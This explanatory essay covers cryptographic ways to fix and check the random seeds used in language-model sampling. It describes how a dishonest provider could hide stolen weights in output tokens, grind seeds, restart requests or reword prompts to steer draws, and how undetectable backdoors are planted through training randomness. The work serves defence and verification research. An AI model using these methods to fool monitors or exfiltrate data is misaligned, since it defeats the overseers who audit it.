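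How serious this is depends on what the provider wants to send. At 32 bits per answer, a 256-bit encryption key fits into eight answers, but a large model takes much longer. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a data centre that sends out a terabyte of text a day, in answers of about two kilobytes each. The provider could smuggle out 2 gigabytes a day in that text, so sending a one-terabyte model would take about 500 days.

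### An assumption behind checking

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the random numbers in their checking scheme come from a trusted cryptographic generator, that they are tied to the particular request, and that the adversary cannot choose, bias or adaptively influence them. They explicitly rule out restarting until a desired draw appears.

The scheme's guarantees fail if an adversary picks the seed. Its leakage bounds limit only what an adversary can hide in the small leeway that rounding errors leave, and the formal game behind those bounds uses a randomly drawn seed. An adversary who picks the seed doesn't need that leeway, because every token can match perfectly while the seed carries the message.

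The paper isn't entirely consistent here, since its general threat model lets outside attackers set the seeds and sampling settings of their own queries. An outside accomplice who sets a seed already knows it, so the seed cannot carry stolen data out. But the accomplice could search for combinations of prompt and seed in which rounding decides unusually many tokens, giving someone inside more leeway. Rinberg and colleagues recommend long seeds, mixed with a secret key, so that nobody can predict the draws.

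### Backdoors planted through training randomness

Training also uses random numbers, and tampering with them can do lasting damage. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

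One construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses random Fourier features, a method that multiplies each input by a matrix of random numbers, takes cosines of the results, and trains only the weights that combine them. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, but draws the matrix from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this reverses the cosines' signs and flips the decision. An inspector who has all the weights, training data and random numbers still cannot feasibly find the pattern without solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

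The result covered only this method and networks with a single hidden layer, and later work has weakened and extended it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice-based backdoor gave its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better. They also built a stronger kind for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The trainer changes only how that layer's random numbers are generated. Given any input, the trainer can find another that the network treats as nearly identical, which nobody else can feasibly do. The honest and tampered models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help distinguish them.

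These attacks also seem easy to carry out. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the 2022 version with two ordinary numerical libraries and could not distinguish the result from clean models using statistical tests. Large language models are harder to attack this way because they normally train their first layer too. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers them, but relies on a form of program obfuscation that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

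The remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest would also suit sampling. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, if at least one server is honest. They add that these remedies help only when the outside company contributes nothing but computing power. A company that also designs the training method can hide a backdoor elsewhere.

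### Settings, restarts and wording

A provider that cannot influence the seed may still control the token probabilities it is applied to. As in the earlier variable-name example, changing the temperature can make the same random number select a different token. If the provider can choose among a hundred combinations of temperature and filtering rules after it learns the seed, it has up to 6.6 bits of choice. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require the provider to fix the configuration for each session and attest to it.

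Restarts are harder to rule out because honest systems fail too. A provider could compute an answer, dislike it, and report a timeout. If the user's software then retries up to three times with new seeds, the provider gets up to four draws, which raises the chance of a 5% outcome to 18.5%. A log of completed answers would look normal. Rinberg and colleagues call for a limit on retries and a record that auditors can inspect. Reusing the same seed and prompt after a failure would remove most of the incentive, since the second attempt would give the same answer.

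Someone who knows the seed has the most options when wording the prompt. Suppose the random number is 0.79, which selects "sum" because that token covers 0.5 to 0.8. If a slight rewording lowers the probability of "total" from 0.50 to 0.48 and raises that of "result" from 0.20 to 0.22, "sum" now ends at 0.78 and the same random number selects "result". Every later token then follows a different context. A provider that adds instructions, or even just the date, to each request can try many such variants. So can a user or another model that writes the prompt after learning the seed.

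These options multiply, so four restarts, eight settings and sixteen wordings give 512 possible draws, or up to 9 bits, even if the provider never chooses a seed. To prevent this, the prompt and settings have to be final before anyone who can change them learns the seed, and every aborted request has to count as a draw.

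## How can a seed be fixed so that no one chose it?

A provider cannot grind a seed that it neither chose nor knew in advance. In *SoK*, a survey of services that publish random values, Choi, Manoj and Bonneau judge the services by these two properties, which they call unbiasability and unpredictability. Two parties who distrust each other can nearly achieve both without a trusted source of randomness, as long as each fixes its contribution before seeing the other's.

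### Coin flipping by telephone

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Neither will accept a toss that only the other can see.

In the simplest version, Alice and Bob agree on a one-way function f. Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x). Bob can't work out x, so he guesses whether it is even or odd. Alice then sends x, and Bob recomputes f(x) to check that she hasn't changed it. He wins if he guessed right.

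An ordinary one-way function isn't enough for this. It could be hard to invert and still reveal whether x is even. Alice might also know an even and an odd number with the same f(x), and reveal whichever one wins. Blum's protocol avoids both problems. Bob multiplies two large secret primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n. Alice sends back the remainder of x² after division by n. That remainder has four square roots modulo n, two with a Jacobi symbol of +1 and two with −1. Anyone can compute this symbol quickly without knowing the primes. Bob then guesses the symbol of Alice's x.

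If n = 21 = 3 × 7 and Alice picks 2, she sends 4, whose roots modulo 21 are 2, 5, 16 and 19. The symbol is −1 for 2 and 19, and +1 for 5 and 16. Bob can't tell which root she started from, even though he knows the primes. To cheat, Alice would need a root with the opposite symbol, such as 5. But 5 − 2 = 3 is a factor of 21, so finding such a root would let her factor n. With primes of 80 digits, that was far beyond what computers could do in 1981.

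Hash-based commitments now do the same thing with less arithmetic. They still serve Blum's purpose, which was to make an adversary use a random number when she would rather pick her own.

### A protocol for one model request

The same idea works for a single request to a model. The provider takes one side and the verifier takes the other.

1. They fix the request. The record lists the model version, the sampling method and settings, and the full prompt, including anything the provider adds. They log a hash of the record with a serial number, and the two together identify the request.
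2. The provider picks a random 256-bit value a and logs a commitment to it. The verifier does the same with its own value b. Each commitment includes its author's name and the request identifier.
3. The provider reveals a, then the verifier reveals b. Each checks the other's value against the commitment.
4. Both compute the seed, which is the hash of a, b and the request identifier.
5. The provider draws the output with this seed and logs both.

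A toy version uses numbers below 1,000 and adds them instead of hashing. Suppose the provider commits to 417 and the verifier to 805. The sum is 1,222, and dropping the thousands leaves 222, so the random number is 0.222. In the earlier example of a variable name, that selects "total". To get "sum", the provider would have needed a value from 695 to 994, but it couldn't know that when it committed.

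The result is uniformly random if at least one party is honest. Suppose the verifier is honest and picks b uniformly at random. The verifier's commitment hides b, so the provider has to choose a without knowing b, and the provider's own commitment prevents it from changing a later. For any a and any result s, exactly one of the 1,000 possible values of b gives s, so every result has a probability of 1/1,000, whatever the provider did. The same argument applies if only the provider is honest.

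If the parties combine their values with a hash instead of addition, the proof treats the hash as a random function. A cheating party can then learn something about the seed in advance only by correctly guessing the honest party's 256-bit value and hashing it. The chance that any of T guesses is correct is at most T/2²⁵⁶.

*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) uses the addition version for any number of servers and names it after Morra, an ancient guessing game. The servers open their commitments in reverse order, so the last to commit is the first to open. The order matters because the commitments allow arithmetic on hidden values. From a commitment to 417, anyone can compute a commitment to −417 without knowing the number. A cheating server that opened second could wait for the first to reveal 417, then reveal −417, and so make the sum zero every time. In reverse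 order, the cheating server has to open first, which it can't do because it doesn't yet know the number. In the five-step protocol, the names inside the commitments prevent plain copying.

Changing the order of the steps can break the protocol. If the provider reveals a before the verifier has committed, the verifier can choose b to influence the seed. If the seed is a sum, the verifier can set it to any value, and if the seed is a hash, the verifier can try many values of b and keep the one that gives the seed it prefers. If the parties compute the seed before they reveal anything, the seed can depend only on the commitments, so whoever commits last can try many commitments and post the one that gives the seed it prefers. If the provider draws the output before the seed exists, the output doesn't depend on the recorded seed, and recomputing the output from that seed will expose the mismatch.

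Committing before the request is fixed does less harm, because neither party can compute the seed while both values are secret. But someone who obtained both values early could adjust the prompt to suit the seed. Fixing the request after the parties have revealed their values is unsafe, because the provider can then try different wordings and settings.

### The last party to reveal

The proof assumes that everyone opens their commitment. Whoever opens last knows the other values and can work out the result before deciding whether to open their own.

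Suppose the result is a fair coin toss and a refusal leads to a new toss. The last party wins the first toss half the time. When it loses, it claims its connection failed and wins the new toss half the time. Its chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

Colluders can still influence the seed if the parties carry on without the missing value. If m colluders open last, each can reveal or withhold their value, which gives them 2^m combinations to choose from. Three colluders can therefore pick from eight seeds, or 3 bits of free choice.

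Blum knew about this and relied on the courts. Alice might dislike Bob's guess and say that it never arrived, or Bob might dislike the result and say that Alice never sent x. In Blum's protocol the important messages are signed, so a judge can order the parties to finish. Choi (2025) points out in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings* that other participants can't tell deliberate withholding from a network failure.

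In the protocol above, the provider opens first, so it gains nothing by refusing at that stage. But once it learns b, it can compute the seed and the whole answer, then report an outage if it dislikes the answer. The provider can therefore reject an answer after computing it, whichever party opens first, unless the rules make it repeat a failed request with the same seed or count the failure against it. The verifier could also refuse to open b after seeing a, which matters if it is colluding with whoever will read the answer.

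### Why more messages do not solve it

A longer exchange can reduce the advantage of quitting, but not to zero. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two parties who exchange messages for r rounds and then each output a bit. If two honest parties output the same bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε, some cheating strategy biases the honest party's bit at least ε/(4r + 1) away from 50%. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2, so a cheater can achieve a bias of at least 1.2 percentage points with 10 rounds and 0.12 with 100.

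The proof follows each party's default, which is Cleve's name for the bit that party would output if the other stopped sending messages. Before the parties exchange any messages, their defaults are independent, so they agree no more often than chance unless one is already biased. A cheat can exploit such a bias by quitting at once. At the end, the defaults agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Each message updates one default, so at least one update must make agreement noticeably more likely.

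A cheat that wants the other party to output 1 plays honestly up to that update and then checks its own default. If it is 1, the cheat sends one more message, which makes the other party's default more likely to be 1, and quits. If it is 0, the cheat quits immediately, because the message would make the other party's default more likely to be 0. Cleve lists 4r + 1 simple strategies, most of this kind, and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them has a bias that large.

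A party can cheat without breaking any cryptography. The result also holds for larger groups if half the members are dishonest. The first bit of a seed is such a coin, so an ordinary exchange between a provider and a verifier can't remove the influence of a party that is willing to quit.

Cleve also described a protocol that limits how much a party can gain by quitting early. One party encrypts r random bits in advance. In each round, the other sends a random bit, and the first party releases the key to one of its own. Each pair of bits gives one coin, and the majority of the r coins decides the result. If a key fails to arrive, the other party fills in the remaining bits at random. With 101 rounds, the first 100 coins split evenly about 8% of the time. If the first party withholds only the last key, and only when those coins are tied and the last one would make it lose, it wins 52% of the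 time instead of 50%. Quitting at a better moment gains more, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. Choi reports that later protocols reach Cleve's limit of order 1/r.

For one car, a small bias hardly matters. A provider that answers millions of requests can exploit a small bias many times over.

### Penalties, defaults and recovery

The simplest remedy is to fine participants who refuse to reveal their values. In *Good things come to those who wait*, Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues give the example of RANDAO, the random number protocol of the Ethereum blockchain, which penalises participants who fail to reveal. If winning a fair coin toss is worth V, another toss after a loss is worth V/2, so the penalty has to exceed V/2. This works only if someone can estimate V, which is difficult when the prize is a copy of a valuable model. The fine also punishes honest participants whose connections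 fail. Bonneau and colleagues add that such systems still need an honest majority to guarantee any security.

The parties could agree in advance that a missing value counts as zero. This prevents endless restarts, but the last party can still choose between the seed made with its own value and the seed made with zero. If the seed decides a fair coin flip, at least one of the two seeds gives the result that party wants 75% of the time, the same as if it could refuse once without penalty.

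A better remedy is to recover the value that the party withheld. With secret sharing, each participant splits its value into pieces and gives one to every member of the group, and any t of the n members can reconstruct it. If there are five members and t is 3, two colluders can neither read an honest member's value early nor prevent the others from recovering a missing one, but three colluders can do both. The group therefore needs an honest majority, so a provider and verifier would have to bring in other parties. Bonneau and colleagues note that reading values early leaves no public trace, whereas blocking a recovery does.

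Audit rules can also count a refusal as a failure. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) does this when a data holder fails to disclose an item selected for inspection. The same rule would suit cases where a model provider fails to return an answer, but the provider would have to accept that ordinary outages also count as failures.

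### Beacons

With a beacon, the random value comes from outside the exchange, so no party reveals last. Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983, imagining a satellite that would broadcast signed random numbers. NIST runs a beacon, and its users must trust NIST not to choose the values or learn them early.

The drand service spreads this trust over a group of operators called the League of Entropy. Its "quicknet" network publishes a random value every three seconds. A threshold number of operators must sign each round together, and the value is the hash of their joint signature. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the operators can't try several and keep the best. Users have to trust that the number of colluding operators stays below the threshold. A group that reached it could compute future values but couldn't change them.

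A beacon makes the two secret values unnecessary. The parties log the request, name a future beacon round, and later hash the request record with that round's value to get the seed. Because the record is part of the hash, different requests get different seeds. NIST describes the same construction for choosing audit samples.

The log then needs a trustworthy clock, because a provider that could backdate a request could write it after seeing the beacon. Karamuk and colleagues have several independent servers register each submission, and at least one has to report the time honestly. Their scheme uses the second beacon round after the one current at signing, which gives the submission two to five seconds to reach the servers. That delay would annoy someone chatting with a model but hardly matters for a batch of overnight coding tasks. Using one beacon value for a whole day's requests would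 avoid most of the waiting, but people could then write prompts to suit a value they already knew.

### Delay functions

A delay function takes a known amount of time to compute, however many processors work on it. The Unicorn protocol, which Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski introduced in 2015, uses one to stop the last contributor from steering the seed. Everyone publishes a random value within a fixed period, such as one minute. The protocol hashes the values together and runs the result through a delay function that takes longer than the whole period. The last contributor can see all the other values but can't work out in time which value would produce a seed they want.

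Only one participant needs to be honest, and with a verifiable delay function, everyone else can check the slow computation quickly. Participants must instead trust an estimate of how fast an adversary can compute, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In 1999, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle based on a delay function and expected it to take 35 years to solve. Someone solved it 20 years later, after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary desktop processor.

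Bonneau and colleagues proved that any protocol that beats Cleve's limit contains at least a weak delay function. In Cleve's attack, the cheating party has to compute its own default bit before it decides whether to quit. If no such attack succeeds, at least one of those bits must be impossible to predict reliably in the time available, although an honest party can compute it eventually. They also showed that a weak delay function is enough to build a full beacon that works even if all but one of the participants are dishonest.

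Waiting for a delay function on every model request would be slow. In Choi's Bicorn protocol, participants commit and reveal as usual, and the delay is needed only if someone refuses to reveal. A slow computation can then open that person's commitment, so refusing doesn't change the result.

### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function, or VRF, turns a secret key and a public input into a random-looking value and a proof that the value is correct. Anyone with the matching public key can check the proof, and each input has only one valid value.

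A verifier could register a public key once and then apply its verifiable random function (VRF) to every request record, so that the provider couldn't predict the seeds and the verifier couldn't choose them. This method requires fewer messages than exchanging commitments, and the seed can stay secret until the verifier releases it.

However, the holder of the key can compute the seed for any prompt, so it must not write the prompts or collude with anyone who does. It must also register the key before the requests exist, or it could generate many keys and register the one with the best results. A provider that held the key could try different wordings in private, unless the input also contained something it couldn't know in advance, such as a future beacon value.

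### Who may know the seed, and when

The seed has to stay secret until the request is final. The provider then normally needs the random numbers to draw the tokens, but if it knows all of them from the start, it can plan ahead.

The fixed-seed check still leaves a provider some room to hide a message in its output. In the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues, rounding errors made about 2% of tokens ambiguous, so a verifier would have to accept more than one token at those positions. A provider that knows the whole seed can work out where these positions will fall and arrange its message around them.

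Besides the long seed and the secret key (K) mentioned earlier, Rinberg and colleagues propose three stricter measures:

- The random number for each token depends on all the text so far. It is the hash H(K, σ, x), where σ is the seed and x is the prompt plus the tokens already chosen. When the number depends only on the position, the provider knows the number for token 18 whatever it writes as token 17. Under the stricter rule, each version of the text has its own random numbers, and the provider has to compute them separately.
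- A trusted machine expands the seed into a much longer one before passing it to the provider. If the seed were short, the provider could hide it in the answer for a receiver. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, an answer of 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,500 bits, so the expanded seed has to be longer than that.
- The trusted machine keeps K and hands out one random number at a time. The provider has to settle on a token before it gets the number for the next one.

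The last measure makes a large difference if the receiver doesn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a simplified model in which 2% of tokens allow two choices and the rest allow only one. A provider that can compute the random numbers itself, but has time for only a limited search, can send little more than 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits in 500 tokens.

A provider that gets one number at a time can't plan ahead. It controls 2% of the tokens, and the rest look random to the receiver, who would read a one-bit signal at each token correctly about 51% of the time. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the receiver gets 0.0003 bits per token, or one bit in about seven 500-token answers. The formula printed in the paper gives 0.86 bits per token for the same case, which is probably a mistake because it exceeds the paper's supposedly weaker limit.

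Rinberg and colleagues warn that an adversary might find prompts with more ambiguous tokens. The third measure also requires contact with the trusted machine at every token, although they argue that the cryptography adds little overhead compared with running the model.

A verifier needs the seed, and the key K if the scheme uses one, to recompute a logged output. If the provider publishes them so that anyone can check the output, a receiver can also use them to decode it. Publishing late doesn't prevent this, because the receiver can save the answers and decode them afterwards. The stricter limits above therefore hold only if the seed and key stay with trusted auditors. A seed made only from a beacon value and a public request record becomes public as soon as the beacon publishes its value. Mixing in a private value from the verifier would keep the seed secret, but outsiders then couldn't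 check the output until the verifier disclosed that value.

If the main worry is that a provider picks programs with a security hole, publishing the seed after the draw does no harm, because no secret message is involved. Keeping the seeds private is safer if the main worry is stolen model weights.

### Where people use the pattern

Several systems combine commitments with randomness that arrives later, but they mostly use it to choose what to audit rather than to sample a model's output. Rinberg and colleagues use a seed to sample model output, but they assume a trusted generator supplies it and don't specify an exchange like the five steps above.

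Biswas and Cormode use jointly made coins in differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise to published statistics. A dishonest publisher could tilt the result of a vote and blame the noise. Their protocol mixes public coins with random bits that the publisher keeps private. The publisher then proves that it generated the noise properly, without revealing the noise. If a server refuses to open its commitment, the coin-making protocol aborts, so the last server to reveal can still force a restart. The protocol uses the coins to make noise for statistics, not to select text.

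*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which strangers' computers run parts of a language model and check one another's work. The computers commit to their hidden states (the intermediate numbers inside the model). A verifiable random function (VRF), using the key of the scheduler that assigns the work, then selects which of those numbers they must disclose for comparison. The VRF also selects which computers run the model and which check the work, but it never draws tokens.

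In their security analysis, Wang and colleagues describe a simpler version that takes the seed from a hash of all the commitments. They argue that no participant can predict this seed when it commits, but the last one to commit can if it sees the others' commitments. It can compute the seed its own commitment would produce before posting it, and if it has faked some of its numbers, it can change the fakes until the draw misses them. The VRF prevents this unless the scheduler helps it cheat.

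Karamuk and colleagues deal with a different kind of audit, in which the owner of a private dataset, such as a secret set of test questions for AI models, wants to show outsiders a fair sample. The owner commits to every item and registers the list, and a later drand value selects the items to disclose. In their tests on local servers, all 807 accepted submissions used the intended beacon round.

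The owner could still register several versions of the list and show only the draw it liked best. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample contains 100. One draw misses every bad item 35% of the time, but an owner with five secret attempts gets at least one clean sample 88% of the time. The auditor therefore agrees on a name for the audit beforehand, and each honest server accepts only one list under that name. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers directly which list they hold, so the owner can't secretly discard a bad result. However, a genuine server failure can cause an honest owner to fail the audit. An auditor that accepts any name or signing key gets no protection, because the owner can start again under another one.

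## How can a verifier check that the fixed seed was used?

Fixing a seed in advance achieves little if the provider can secretly draw the answer with a different one. To rule this out, a verifier has to recompute the draws. But two computers that correctly run the same model with the same seed don't always produce the same tokens, so the verifier must tolerate some differences, and a dishonest provider can pass off tampering as one of them.

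### Replaying the draws

The fixed-seed check of Rinberg and colleagues works as follows:

1. A trusted log records the prompt, the seed and the output, along with the model version and sampling settings.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished output through its own copy of the model in a single pass. A language model computes a next-token distribution at every position of a text it reads, so one pass gives all the distributions the verifier needs.
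3. At each position, the verifier derives the random numbers from the seed and redoes the draw.
4. It compares its token with the logged one and counts the mismatches.

In the earlier variable-name example, the random number 0.62 gives "sum". If the log contains "total" at that position, the verifier counts a mismatch.

The verifier uses the logged text as context throughout. If the model wrote a fresh answer instead, one mismatch would make all later comparisons useless, because a text that begins "the cat sat on" continues differently from one that begins "the cat sat beside". The single pass is also faster than generation, because a model must generate tokens one after another but can process existing ones in parallel. Rinberg and colleagues put the gain in throughput at 3 to 10 times.

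The verifier has to reproduce the behavior of the provider's sampling software exactly. Ollama, for example, doesn't draw a random number when its filtering rules leave only one possible token. A verifier that drew one anyway would use the wrong random numbers for the rest of the answer. Many providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The provider would then have to log how each token was produced. *DiFR* outlines a check for this case but does not test it.

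The verifier also needs the model's weights. Users can check an open model themselves, but for a closed one they have to rely on the company or an auditor to whom the company gives access to the weights.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

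A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces and adds many of them at once. The split depends on the hardware, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Batch size changes with the number of users, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities a minute later.

This changes the token only when the random number falls near the boundary between two tokens' intervals. If "total" covers the interval from 0 to 0.500 on the provider's machine and from 0 to 0.499 on the verifier's, the two machines disagree only when the random number falls between 0.499 and 0.500. At many positions the model gives one token nearly all the probability, so the machines rarely disagree there.

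Once a token does change, the texts diverge from that point. *DiFR* cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues sent GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a tree that branched wherever the answers differed. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When they repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%.

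The table shows how often the provider's token matched the verifier's in the *DiFR* experiments. The verifier used vLLM on Nvidia H200 processors.

| What the provider ran | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct setup, same hardware | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Correct setup, older A100 processor | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Correct setup, Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
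| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

*DiFR* reports that over 98% of tokens match in honest runs. A provider with the wrong seed still matches at 76% to 85% of positions, because any seed gives the same token when the model is nearly certain, so the 98% figure is weaker evidence of the right seed than it seems. Simply counting matches can also mislead, since for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest provider with different software matched less often than one that used the wrong temperature.

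### Scoring near misses

Rounding can change which token is drawn only when the leading candidates are nearly tied. Token-DiFR, the scoring method that *DiFR* introduces, therefore measures how far each logged token fell short of being selected when the verifier repeats the draw with the fixed seed.

Gumbel-max sampling gives each candidate token a total and picks the token with the highest one. In the earlier example, it picked "result" with −0.109, ahead of "total" with −0.606 and "sum" with −1.390. The verifier scores the logged token by how far its total falls below the highest, so "result" scores 0, "total" scores 0.497 and "sum" scores 1.281. A token that the filtering rules should have excluded would have an infinite score, so the method caps all scores at a fixed maximum.

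In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in a thousand scored above 0.12. The average score was close to 0, compared with 0.51 when the provider used the wrong seed. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs normally produce.

For inverse transform sampling, the method centers a narrow bell curve on the random number and measures how much of the curve's area lies over the logged token's interval. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the logged token, "total", covers 0 to 0.5. If the random number is 0.505, "total" gets a likelihood of 31%, so the verifier could attribute the mismatch to rounding. If the random number is 0.62, the likelihood is practically zero.

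The next table shows how many tokens the verifier needs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, when honest providers may use different processors. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty provider scores higher than a batch from an honest one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Attention cache compressed to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 |
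|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 71% | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% | 83% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% |

A verifier can therefore easily catch a wrong seed within one answer of ordinary length. Small changes take longer to detect, but a verifier with the same hardware as the provider could detect even the temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

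A provider that wants to hide a message might change only a few tokens. The closest test in *DiFR* simulates a bug that replaces 1% of the draws with a random pick between the model's two most likely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score failed to detect the bug, but a score that used only the most extreme 0.01% of values perfectly separated faulty batches from correct ones at 10,000 tokens. So the best way to combine scores depends on what the provider is doing, which the verifier doesn't know. Rinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a single rule because an attacker could spread its changes over one user's answers, many users' answers or all of one processor's output.

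Other methods don't need the seed, but they leave the provider more freedom. A verifier can measure how surprising the text is to the model on average. A provider running a compressed model can defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average is right, but Token-DiFR still detected this tampering. The verifier can also ask for a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, and *DiFR* describes one that reveals 4-bit compression after two tokens. But the fingerprint shows only that the model read the text, so a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the correct model and hand over a perfect fingerprint.

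A high score doesn't prove cheating either. *DiFR* tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. The test used greedy decoding because that needs no seed. Two of the services that differed noticeably from the reference were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

### How much can still leak?

Rinberg and colleagues ask how much stolen data an attacker could send without the verifier noticing. They model this as a game between the attacker and a warden, who stands for the verifier. The attacker has an encoder inside the data centre and a decoder outside, and the two can agree on any plan beforehand.

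1. A referee draws n random bits, which stand for a piece of the stolen weights, and a random seed.
2. The encoder sees both and writes an answer of at most ℓ tokens.
3. The warden checks the answer against the seed. If it raises an alarm, the attacker loses.
4. The decoder reads the answer and tries to name all n bits. In one version of the game it also knows the seed, and in a stricter version it doesn't.

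A blind guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The warden is "(α, ε)-exfiltration secure" if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α and no attacker succeeds with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε.

Rinberg and colleagues allow the attacker to control the server that runs the model, write any outgoing text and send any queries from outside. They assume that the log is complete and unaltered, that the verification server is honest, and that the attacker cannot predict which answers it will check. They also assume that every outgoing message belongs to a logged request, that there are no side channels, such as the timing of replies, and that nobody chose the seed.

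Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family. Each model answered 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations, with answers of at most 500 tokens sampled at temperature 1. The researchers counted how many different tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position, rather than simulating an attack. If the verifier would accept only one token, the attacker can send no information at that position, and if it would accept two, the attacker can send at most one bit. The sum of these amounts is an upper limit on what any attack could send.

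The scores were flawed because about 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also looked at how highly the model ranked each token before the random draw. They called a badly scoring token "suspicious" if it was among the model's top eight, and so could carry at most 3 bits. They called it "dangerous" if it ranked lower, and assumed it could carry as much as a free choice from the whole vocabulary, about 16 bits.

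For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the possible leakage to less than 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² % (0.01%). The lower figure is probably right, because the charts show the rate in per cent. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If errors are independent, at least one false alarm would occur in about 5% of honest 500-token answers at a rate of 0.01%, and in over 99% of them at a rate of 1%.

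The 200-fold slowdown also depends on assuming that, without the check, the thief could send any token at any position. That would produce gibberish, which a simple filter could catch. A careful thief would write text that looks like the model's normal output, and such text can't carry more information than the model's own randomness provides. In the *DiFR* experiments, that randomness was about 0.4 bits per token for the same model on other prompts. A leakage of 0.5% is about 0.08 bits per token, so the check slows a careful thief by a factor of about five. The true factor may be larger, because 0.08 bits is an upper limit that a real attack would probably not reach.

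### What the theorems guarantee

Rinberg and colleagues also prove three limits on leakage. Only Theorem 5.1 allows the receiver to know the seed.

| Theorem | Does the receiver know the seed? | Main condition on the provider | Limit in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Yes | None | τ |
| 5.2 | No | It gets the random numbers one at a time | log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p)·log₂(q − 1) |
| 5.3 | No | It has little time to search for suitable answers | (p + δ)·log₂ q |

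In Theorem 5.1, the verifier computes the probability that an honest run with this seed would produce the whole answer. It raises an alarm if the surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, exceeds τ bits per token. Every answer of ℓ tokens that passes therefore has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) answers can pass, and the choice among them carries at most ℓτ bits. The attacker's advantage over a blind guess is therefore at most (2^(ℓτ) − 1)/2ⁿ.

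The same theorem limits the false-positive rate to |T|^ℓ · 2^(−ℓτ), where |T| is the size of the vocabulary. This bound is below 1, and so informative, only if τ is greater than log₂ |T|, which is about 17 for a vocabulary of 130,000. But with τ at 17, the attacker may send 17 bits per token, as many as with no check. The theorem therefore can't limit both leakage and false alarms at the same threshold. Showing that false alarms are rare at a useful threshold requires measurements of honest runs.

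Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 use the general form of the simplified model described earlier, in which the verifier accepts q tokens at a position with probability p and only one otherwise. The earlier figures used p = 0.02 and q = 2.

Theorem 5.3 then gives 0.02 + δ bits per token. The margin δ covers the chance that the provider finds an answer with unusually many ambiguous positions, and it can't be tiny for short answers. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens and the provider can try 300 candidates. With a total limit of 0.05 bits per token, the proof's estimate of the provider's chance of exceeding it is above 1, so this guarantees nothing. With a limit of 0.08 bits, the estimate falls to about 1 in 25,000. For long texts, δ can be small, so 0.02 is a good guide.

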